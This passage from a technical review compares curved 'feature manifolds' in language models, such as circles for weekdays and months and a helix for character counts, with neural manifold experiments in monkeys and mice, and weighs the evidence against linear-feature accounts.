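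For the months, the predicted and learned positions had an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 for a null with shuffled month labels. The method first rotates the two sets of points into the best alignment, which produces some agreement even between unrelated sets, so the baseline for the 0.96 is 0.35 rather than zero.

### Where a shape comes from and whether a network uses it

A model may use the month circle even though the circle arises from the statistics of text. The text has these statistics because the year has seasons, and a model might exploit the same regularity to work out which month comes five months after November. But the circle can also exist without such a use, as it does in a word-embedding model, which has no later layers that could read an angle from it. Karkada and colleagues therefore treat the origin of a geometry and its role in the model's computation as separate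 research programmes.

The curve also does not show how a later layer would read it. Karkada and colleagues proved that a weighted sum of the waves can recover the underlying coordinate, such as a year, because a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. The error shrinks as more waves are included. A network could therefore represent years on a curve and read them along a single direction, so the curve alone does not favour feature manifolds over linear features.

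The same distinction applies to motor cortex. Even if the rotation were only neurons firing in a fixed order, the muscles might still depend on that order. Testing this requires experiments that change the activity, both in brains and in language models.

### The control a manifold should pass

Before such experiments, researchers should check that a claimed manifold scores better than comparison data that share every simpler property that could produce a similar structure. The comparison data should go through the whole analysis, including any averaging, whitening, projection and alignment, because each of those steps can create structure. Researchers should report the full range of comparison scores beside the score from the real data.

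The properties that surrogates should preserve depend on the claim being tested. Surrogates that preserve correlations are a good test of rotation, because those correlations do not determine how a state moves from one moment to the next. They would be a poor test of whether the months form a circle, because the distances between twelve points follow from their inner products. Surrogates that preserved the correlations between months would therefore largely preserve the circle as well.

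| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| A population's state rotates by a common rule | Tuned neurons with varied delays, sequences of firing, and surrogates with the same averages and correlations |
| Related concepts have a special arrangement | Arbitrary categories and untrained weights |
| Months lie on a circle in calendar order | The same points with shuffled labels |
| A language model has done more than copy the statistics of its text | Word embeddings trained on the same text |

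The last comparison is the hardest for a language model to pass, but there is some evidence that models can. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the months become increasingly circular from layer to layer. A word embedding cannot do this, because it gives "May" the same vector in every sentence.

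## Curved features measured in language models

The dispute over curved features in language models began with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which reported circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in the open-weight models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. At the time, many researchers accepted the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction and that a model's activity is a sum of a few such features. Engels and colleagues challenged the first claim but kept the second.

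### Circles for days and months

A plane might hold two ordinary linear features, so finding a feature that takes up a plane does not refute the claim that features are one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation or shift of its axes separates it into statistically independent parts, as might happen with a place's latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. A circle passes this test. Its coordinates are not independent, because the horizontal one leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, and they are active together, because both coordinates are nonzero at almost every point.

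To search for such features, they grouped directions in an SAE's dictionary that pointed in similar ways, then reconstructed the model's activity from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2, one of the 1,000 groups contained the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. When they ranked GPT-2's groups by how hard they were to split into simpler features, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, though another way of combining the same scores put months 105th. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and could not tell whether few exist or the method missed them.

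They then gave three models simple calendar sums, such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday sums correct | Month sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but gets only about as many sums right as random guessing would, which is about 7 for weekdays and 12 for months. In the two larger models, changing the position on the circle in an early layer altered the answer almost as much as replacing all of that layer's activity for the word.

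A model may represent months on a circle without using that circle to add them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The month circle was present at the word "August" in every layer they examined. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already available after layer 18. Layer 18 contained circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, so the model seems to do the sum with curved features other than the month circle.

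A second doubt is whether models represent any points between the days of the week. Head-direction cells can fill their ring because a head can point in any direction, but a week has only seven days. Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate points by adding "very early" or "very late" to the name of a day, and the activity in layer 30 of Mistral 7B shifted towards the previous or the next day.

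Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that stating a clock time moved the activity in Llama-3.1-8B by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring of days, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The model did represent the time of day, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

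Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps either. Given a sentence like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity stayed on the line between one of the two days and the ring's centre, but moved closer to the centre. When the sentence favoured neither day, the distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when it named one day with certainty.

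Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Activity for the same day was scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once they subtracted that common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters remained. They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This is good evidence about weekdays, but weekdays are the sort of concept least likely to be continuous, and they leave concepts such as colour for later work.

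### Distance along a curve

If positions on a curve stand for values, distances along the curve should correspond to distances between the values. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) worked out when this holds. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. If the values are calendar dates, for example, the distance between 31 December and 1 January is one day.

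They assume that each value has its own point on a sphere of radius 1, and that the points vary continuously with the values. They also assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of two points (the cosine of the angle between them) depends only on the distance d between the values:

cosine similarity = g(d²)

The function g equals 1 when d is zero and falls as d grows. On a sphere of radius 1, the squared straight-line distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small d, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so the straight-line distance is approximately

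√(−2g′(0)) × d

The factor in front of d is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many small steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the distance between the values, even if g is unknown.

Modell and colleagues tested whether distance along a curve in a model's representations matches distance in the concept represented. They used dates and colours in OpenAI text embeddings, each a list of 3,072 numbers summarising a piece of text, and years in layer 7 of GPT-2. They estimated distance along the curve by adding up the steps between neighbouring points. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Colours fitted a colour wheel only weakly.

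The years were in nearly perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the fit improved to a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

The logarithmic scale was tried only after the ordinary calendar scale had failed to fit, so the 0.99 figure is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Dates and colours also matched a simple distance only after PCA had reduced the embeddings to a few axes, and the discarded axes often had clear structure too. The results support an ordered curve with roughly meaningful distances, but they do not show that the model's full representation of a date is a circle.

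Modell and colleagues also found that the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B weave up and down through a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. They suggest that models bend features so that later layers can read more from them with weighted sums. If a value z lies along one straight direction, a weighted sum of the activity can recover z but not z². If the curve also moves along other directions in proportion to z² and z³, weighted sums can produce any cubic function of z.

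### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a curved feature, investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where each line ends when it continues text with a fixed line width. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have this format.

Breaking lines at a fixed width is hard for a language model because it receives tokens rather than characters. It has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

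Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features that followed the character count. They used a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten features in the first two layers each rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two features were active for most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

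Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells on a one-dimensional track. The widening ranges resemble the way animals represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features that respond at a particular distance from the end of the line, much as boundary cells in the brain respond at a particular distance from a wall. The tuning curves are similar, but this does not imply that the brain and the model compute them in the same way.

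Gurnee and colleagues also described the same count geometrically. They averaged the activity in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Six principal axes captured 95 per cent of the variance among these points. The points formed a twisting curve, which looked like a helix when plotted on the first three axes. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, and its linear dimension is six by the 95 per cent threshold. The ten features together reconstructed the curve well, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

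One reason for the bending is resolution. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the largest ones had enormous activations. Another is that the model must compare the count with the line width. It does so in its attention heads, the parts of an attention block that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. A head scores a match by an inner product. If the count i and the width w were single numbers, the score would be proportional to i × w, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are equal. If they were angles on a circle, the score would be

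cos(θᵢ − θ_w)

which is highest when they match. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to where the count is a few characters short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the space left.

The researchers tested the character count causally in two ways. First, they deleted the subspace containing the curve from one early layer and compared the effect with deleting random subspaces of the same size. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Second, in the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

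The checks show that the model uses the subspace to place line breaks. They are weaker evidence for the curve itself, because neither tests points off the curve. The first removes the whole subspace, and the second only moves the activity between points on the curve.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also reports SAE features with hill-shaped tuning curves, in openly available models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes training a model to make its count representation more like an ideal helix. Compared with ordinary training on the task, this produced a better helix fit over counts from 20 to 300 (R² of 0.34 against 0.19) but a larger average error in the position of line breaks (7.3 characters against 4.6). The ideal helix may lack some irregularity that the model needs.

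### Comparing rival shapes

A researcher who expects a circle and finds one should also ask whether a line or a set of clusters would fit as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built a method for this. The researcher specifies a shape by giving the distance dᵢⱼ that each pair of values should have. For a circle, this is the length of the straight line between two points on its edge. The method then finds a linear map W that takes the activity x into three dimensions and matches those distances as closely as it can. The score, called stress, comes from examples that the method did not use to find W:

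S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Zero is a perfect fit.

Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fitted language models' representations in short questions about three people, such as which of them was born first. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, dates fitted a circle best, and years of historical events usually fitted a semicircle. Frequencies from "every day" to "every 6 years" fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. In a check on a separate task about how long events last, shuffling the labels raised the stress, a measure of misfit, from about 0.11 to 0.63 in Llama-3.2-3B.

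The best shape also depended on the question. Activity at the prompt's last token arranged the birthdays in a circle when the prompt asked who was born first, but formed clusters by season when the same list of birthdays ended with "The only one born in summer is". A feature manifold is therefore specific to a layer, a token and a task, and a model may not have a single shape for dates.

The scores for different shapes were often close, and establishing a clear winner for each task took 500 rounds of resampling. The flexibility of the linear map W may partly explain this. If each of the twelve months had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, one linear map could place the months on a circle and another could place them on a line. Low stress therefore means only that weighted sums of the activity can produce the shape, not that the activity has that shape and no other.

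A close fit to a circle did not guarantee accurate answers. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest stress for the circle of dates, about 0.04, but chose the right person only 36 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B had a slightly higher stress, about 0.05, and was right 93 per cent of the time. But among the three Llama models that did better than chance, lower stress was associated with higher accuracy (correlation of about 0.5).

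### How an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features on one curve, and a small example explains why an SAE would produce such a set. Suppose that the activity lies on a circle of radius 1, at angle θ, and that an SAE has a unit whose direction is at angle φ. The unit measures how far the activity extends along its direction, subtracts a threshold of 0.866, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

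f = max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.866)

Since 0.866 is the cosine of 30 degrees, the unit is active only when θ is within 30 degrees of φ, a 60-degree arc. Twelve such units spaced 30 degrees apart cover the whole circle.

| Angle of the activity | Unit at 0° | Unit at 30° | The other ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.134 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0 |
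| 30° | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |

Each column is part of a tuning curve with a single bump, like that of a head-direction cell. No single unit represents the circle, but adding the active directions, weighted by their outputs, recovers the angle to within about two degrees.

Three directions 120 degrees apart could reconstruct the circle exactly, but nearly every point would need two of them. With twelve evenly spaced directions, every point is within 15 degrees of one of them, and that direction alone can account for at least 93 per cent of the squared length of the activity. Because training pushes an SAE to use few directions at a time, the SAE tends to divide the circle among many directions.

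Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, developed a general theory of this. They model activity as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where mᵢ is a position on manifold i, fᵢ places that position in activation space, and only a few manifolds contribute at once. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model becomes the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

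A sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold in several ways. In "capture", a small fixed group of directions spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and their activations act as coordinates. In "shattering", each direction covers its own part of the manifold, with little overlap. In "dilution", which falls between the two, many partly redundant directions are active over overlapping regions.

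Bhalla and colleagues proved that an idealised SAE captures a manifold if it reconstructs the activity accurately, has k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and has no two directions with a cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1). For a flat circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3. Neighbouring units in the twelve-unit example have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so the guarantee does not apply to that example.

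They then built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured the manifolds best when it used about four directions at a time. Using fewer shattered the manifolds, and using more diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. All five diluted the manifolds. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as the researchers added directions, well past the number of dimensions the curve occupied. On the curve for years, some SAE features followed the decade and others followed the last digit, becoming active once every ten years. A last-digit feature has many separate peaks along the curve, much as a grid cell has many firing fields in a room.

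Since the pieces are scattered through a large dictionary, researchers need a way to put them back together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that pointed in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by when they were active. They recorded each feature i as sᵢ = 1 if active and −1 if not, and fitted the probability of each overall pattern with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

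p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether features i and j tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Features that capture a manifold together have positive couplings, while features that shatter it have negative ones because the activity can't be in two places on the manifold at once. A strong coupling, whether positive or negative, therefore suggests that two features belong to the same manifold.

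In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model's couplings clearly separated the three groups, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well as the couplings. The test had only nine features, and the earlier success with days and months shows that grouping by direction can also work. In the twelve-unit example, opposite units point in opposite directions, but each unit's direction is similar to its neighbours', so a chain of similar directions links the whole circle unless neighbouring units are too far apart.

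The Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups when applied to an SAE's whole dictionary. It also found a group nobody had been looking for that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround. Features that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings, and the recovered shapes can be no better than the SAE features that make them up.

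It is unclear whether different SAEs divide a curve into the same pieces. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different starting points may learn different features because a curve can be divided equally well in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. They suspect that the start of the line acts as an anchor, which a closed circle would not have.

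### What the labels of single features miss

Splitting a curve into several features does little harm if their labels make it obvious what the whole curve represents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) describes a temperature curve with a feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Anyone who read both labels could guess what the curve represents.

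The curve of words that rhyme with "door" is harder to identify from its feature labels. Of the 23 labels, 17 mention words or fragments that contain the letters "or", such as "Port", "morph" and "absorption". The other six include human evolutionary history, the sides of triangles, and legal terms such as "Petitioner". A reader with the full list would probably notice the shared spelling, but the curve is about sound, and it also includes "car", which does not contain "or". Grouping the labels narrows the search, and the order of the words along the curve reveals the rhyme.

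T-Tech found the same problem with line breaks, where automatic labels often missed that a feature involved counting. Gurnee and colleagues had trouble even when they read the examples themselves. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only after plotting each one against the character count. Neuroscientists would call these plots tuning curves, and to make them the researchers first had to know which variable to plot the features against.

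Another solution is to look for subspaces from the start. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replaced single directions with blocks of up to 16 directions that become active together. In DINOv3, a vision model, the average block used only two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues infer that most concepts in such models are multidimensional. However, their method allows every concept more than one dimension, and points that fill a three-dimensional subspace need not form a curved shape. It is also uncertain whether language models would give similar numbers.

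### The case for linear features

Defenders of linear features can accept most of these measurements. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Modell and colleagues start from a version of the linear hypothesis in which each feature has its own subspace, where it can form a curve, and the activity is the sum of one vector from each subspace. Goodfire acknowledges that some principled definitions of "linear" permit curved geometry, but uses the word only for a single direction with an intensity.

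The broader definition keeps the part of the hypothesis about sums. Bhalla and colleagues also add manifolds together, but they present this as a model to reason with and do not claim that it holds for real networks.

Intensity along a direction also explains part of the structure of the circles. In GPT-2, the strongest axis for days and months was an intensity that set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as closer to a cone. In Llama-3.1-8B, activity along one day's direction was weaker when the day was in doubt. Seven directions whose strengths reflect confidence are close to what the original linear hypothesis would predict. The days still fall in a circular order, but that could reflect how similar their directions are to one another.

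Linear probes, which predict a value from a weighted sum of the activity, do well even on the character count, the best example of a curved feature. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would mean a typical error of about five characters. Their more elaborate probes, which chose among 150 separate counts, also had a typical error of five, so the linear probes lose little accuracy overall. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model need not store the count on a line just because it can be read along one. A count stored on a helix could also be read this way, because a helix advances steadily along its axis.

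The last step of the line-breaking task is close to linear as well. Late in the model, it represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. The model should break the line when the word is longer than the space, and a flat boundary classifies most cases correctly. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not 91 per cent of the time.

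The heads that compare the count with the line width are the hardest to explain with the linear account, because a single direction for each quantity gives no peak where the two match. Many linear features can still describe those heads, with a weight for how strongly each pair of features interacts. Ten features for the count and ten for the width would require a hundred such weights. The geometric description uses two curves and a rotation instead. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true, apart from small reconstruction errors, and call the extra length of the feature-based description a "complexity tax".

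## Experiments that push activity on and off a manifold

A recording of activity that stays on a ring does not show whether connections between the cells keep it there, or whether downstream cells respond to its position on the ring.

An intervention puts the population in a state it would not have reached by itself. If the connections maintain the ring, activity pushed off it should return. If downstream cells depend on position along the ring, a push along it should change their output in an orderly way. Only pushes off a curve can show whether the curve matters more than the flat space around it. The causal checks in the character-counting study did not include any pushes of this kind.

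Neuroscientists cannot set the activity of a whole brain area the way a researcher can overwrite every activation in a layer of a language model. They have instead rewarded animals for producing particular patterns of activity, or stimulated a few chosen neurons.

### Learning to control a cursor under a new rule

In *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014), two rhesus monkeys controlled a cursor with neural activity recorded by electrodes in their primary motor cortex. A computer translated the activity of 85 to 91 units (a unit is all the spikes that one electrode detects) into the cursor's velocity. The monkeys had up to 7.5 seconds to move the cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets. Because the experimenters wrote the translation rule, they knew exactly which patterns of activity would succeed.

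Each day began with 80 trials that showed how the units normally varied together. Sadtler and colleagues summarised this with factor analysis:

u = Λz + μ + noise

Here u is the list of spike counts in a 45-millisecond window, z is a list of ten factors the units share, Λ is a table of how strongly each unit follows each factor, and μ is the average of u. The noise is separate for each unit. The patterns that the ten factors can produce make up what Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold. The computer estimated the factors from the spikes, then calculated the velocity from the factors.

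The experimenters changed this two-step rule in two ways. For a within-manifold change, they shuffled the ten factors before the computer calculated the velocity. For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the units before the computer estimated the factors.

An example with three neurons shows why the difference might matter. Suppose that A and B share an input and always speed up or slow down together, while C varies separately. Natural changes in the three firing rates then have the form (a, a, c), so they lie in a plane. At first the cursor's speed is A + B. If the new rule is 2C, the monkey can use changes that it already produces, once it discovers that C now controls the cursor. If the new rule is A − B, every natural change gives a − a = 0, and the cursor stays still until the monkey makes A and B change by different amounts. The real rule changes were less extreme, because the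 experimenters avoided rules that looked too hard to use or so easy that they needed no learning.

Performance fell after both kinds of change. Over the next 600 trials for monkey J, or 400 for monkey L, the monkeys regained good control after within-manifold changes but remained poor after outside-manifold ones. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0 (none) to 1 (full recovery) and compared 28 within-manifold sessions with 39 outside-manifold sessions for monkey J, and 14 with 15 for monkey L. Within-manifold scores were significantly higher in both animals (p < 10⁻⁶ and p < 10⁻³). When the original rule returned, the monkeys were briefly worse at it after within-manifold sessions, a usual sign of adaptation, but not after outside-manifold sessions.

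Outside-manifold changes might have been harder for some simpler reason, so Sadtler and colleagues chose changes of both kinds that caused equal initial drops in performance and turned the rule through similar angles. They also matched how far individual units would have to shift their preferred directions. This control matters to the dispute over single neurons and populations because the two kinds of change demanded about as much from each unit taken separately, but differed in which units had to change together. The number of dimensions that the monkey might have to search for a solution was equal across the two kinds of change only for monkey L. For monkey J, an outside-manifold change shuffled 39 units on average, while a within-manifold change shuffled ten factors.

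The Transmitter's essay treats this experiment as the breakthrough that showed manifolds are more than convenient pictures. The result is strong, but it supports a narrower claim than the word "manifold" suggests. The intrinsic manifold was flat by construction, so the experiment did not test for curvature. Ten dimensions was also an approximation, since the best estimate varied from 4 to 16 from day to day. The limit held over a few hours, but Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might let the manifold expand or turn.

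The same contrast appears in a simulated network. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a recurrent network trained to reach for eight targets. Rotating its activity within the manifold did not disrupt performance, but rotating it off the manifold did, even when nothing in the simulation confined the activity to the manifold. The rotations did not change the recurrent connections, so they tested how well a decoder fits existing activity more than whether a network can learn new patterns.

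### Running a sequence backwards

A monkey that can produce every state on a manifold might still be unable to choose their order. Emily Oby and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a similar interface. They first recorded the sequences of activity that occurred naturally in the motor cortex, then challenged monkeys to produce different ones. Pecchia reports in *The one-way paths of neural population activity* that one challenge was to reverse a natural sequence. The monkeys could see on a screen how to depart from the natural sequence and would be rewarded for doing so, but they could not change it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that they failed to move the activity sideways, even after extended practice.

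In Sadtler's experiment, monkeys may have failed because the required states were out of reach. That can't explain the failure in the backwards task, because a reversed path passes through the same states as the original. The monkeys couldn't reverse the order in which their neural activity moved through those states. A rule that sets how each state leads to the next explains this, while a set of tuning curves to the current movement, or a manifold described only by its shape, does not.

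The experiment therefore supports the dynamical account of motor cortex, but it does not settle the dispute over rotation and travelling waves, because neurons that always fire in a fixed order would also be hard to run backwards. It also does not show where the constraint comes from, which might be the connections within motor cortex or the signals that arrive from elsewhere. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, says the limit applies over one to two hours, and that a change in the sequences would presumably mean the animal had learned a new skill. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, is similarly cautious, concluding that the dynamics cannot change rapidly and may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes.

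### Stimulating chosen cells in the hypothalamus

In both monkey experiments, the experimenters changed the task and let the monkey change its own activity. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, changed the activity directly. They studied a part of the mouse hypothalamus that contributes to aggression, where earlier recordings had suggested a line attractor. A line attractor is a line of states where activity can rest, or nearly rest, and to which activity drifts back when it is off the line. The position of the activity along this line seemed to track how aggressive the mouse was.

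The microscope required the mouse's head to stay still, so the mouse couldn't fight. Vinograd and colleagues instead let it watch other mice fight. In freely moving mice, watching a fight involves largely the same cells as fighting. The researchers fitted a model with two main dimensions to the recordings. Activity along the first dimension changed slowly and followed the line attractor, while activity along the second, at right angles to the first, rose and fell quickly. They then removed the other mice, picked the five cells that contributed most to one dimension and responded reliably to light, and stimulated them in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

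If the line attractor is real, pushes along it should add up. Suppose each pulse moves the state by 1 and the push fades with a time constant of 100 seconds, which is within the range found in these mice. About 82 per cent of a push remains after 20 seconds, so three pulses 20 seconds apart bring the state to 1, then 1.82, then 2.49. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2 per cent remains after 20 seconds, so every pulse starts almost from zero.

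In eight mice, pulses to cells of the slow dimension moved the activity step by step along the line, until it reached a limit after about the third pulse. In seven mice, pulses to cells of the fast dimension pushed the activity off the line, and it returned before the next pulse. In the most telling test, Vinograd and colleagues first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to its new position on the line, not to where it had started. Stimulating randomly chosen cells that belonged to neither dimension did not move the activity along either one.

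They also looked for the connections that could produce this behaviour. Stimulating a single cell of the slow dimension raised activity in other cells of that dimension but had little effect on cells of the fast one. Across the eight mice, the strength of this coupling accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how slowly activity decayed along the line. Eight animals is a small sample for a correlation, but the result links slow decay in the population to coupling that can be measured between pairs of cells.

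*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a cruder version of the sideways push in freely moving female mice. Briefly inhibiting the network pushed activity off the line. Afterwards, activity returned to the nearest resting point, regardless of where on the line it had been before the inhibition.

These are the most direct tests of a manifold in a mammal's brain, and they support the claim that the population's own dynamics bring activity back to the line. They do not show that position on the line makes a mouse aggressive, because the stimulation produced no obvious change in behaviour. The experiments are strong evidence for a population-level variable, but not for a curved one, because the line is straight in the fitted model. In interpretability terms, the variable is a linear feature, meaning one direction with an intensity, and the network can hold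 its value for a minute or more.

### When one cell changes behaviour

Stimulating one cortical neuron among tens of thousands sometimes has an effect, which it should not if only populations mattered. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reviews experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker. Single-cell stimulation in the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, produced a weak but significant behavioural response, while the same procedure in the thalamus did not. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, also describe effects on the state of the whole brain and say the mechanism is unresolved.

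*Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes the average effect in the barrel cortex as rather small. It also cites a study of mouse visual cortex in which stimulating one cell activated only 20 of 1,152 nearby excitatory cells. One type of inhibitory cell responded more often, in 5 of 17 cases. It is unclear how this sparse and partly inhibitory response affects behaviour.

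The effect becomes reliable with more cells. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that trained mice could detect the stimulation of about 14 cells in the barrel cortex, and that detection stopped improving at about 37. The groups of cells were arbitrary, and the mice could detect smaller groups as they learned.

Stimulation experiments show that a brain can be sensitive to very few neurons, but they don't show that single neurons are the units it normally works with. Forcing one neuron to fire moves the population's state along that neuron's axis, usually in a direction that natural activity would not take. A mouse that has learned to report the stimulation may be detecting unusual activity without using the signal that neuron normally contributes.

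This explanation works less well for an experiment in the hippocampus. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, picked out place cells that fired at important locations in a virtual environment. Stimulating a small number of them was enough to bias what mice did in a spatial memory task, so the tuning used to choose the cells was a useful guide to what they could do. A population theorist can accept this too, since activating several place cells for one location also moves the population towards its usual state for that location.

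### Steering a language model along a curve

In a language model, a researcher can write any state into a layer and see what the model does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes between the same pair of states. One is the straight line that ordinary steering follows, and the other is a curve fitted to the model's natural activity.

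They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of simple question, whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. For each possible answer, such as Wednesday, they averaged the activity in layer 28 over all questions with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, each of which is a list of probabilities for the possible answers plus one for everything else. When the model answers "Wednesday", it also gives a little probability to Tuesday and Thursday, so the outputs for the seven days form a ring as well.

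To steer from Monday to Thursday, for example, they replaced the activity with each of 50 points in turn, along either the curve or the straight line, and recorded the output. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the probability of unrelated words was sometimes higher than that of any single answer.

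This is unsurprising given the geometry of a ring. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the angle between Monday and Thursday is about 154 degrees, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint is therefore 78 per cent of the way from the circle to the centre, whereas the ambiguous sentences that Gupta and colleagues tested moved the activity only about a quarter of the way in.

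Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural an output p was by its distance from the nearest natural output q:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero if the two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they overlap less. For example, an output split equally between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one that is certain of Monday. They added up this distance along each route.

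They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and searching for states in the model that would produce it. The search stayed within 32 principal axes of the model's activity but did not use the curve fitted to that activity. They then used R² to measure how closely the resulting path of states followed the fitted curve, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Answers | Unnaturalness along the curve | Unnaturalness along the line | R² of the path found from outputs | R² of a straight line |
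|---|---|---|---|---|
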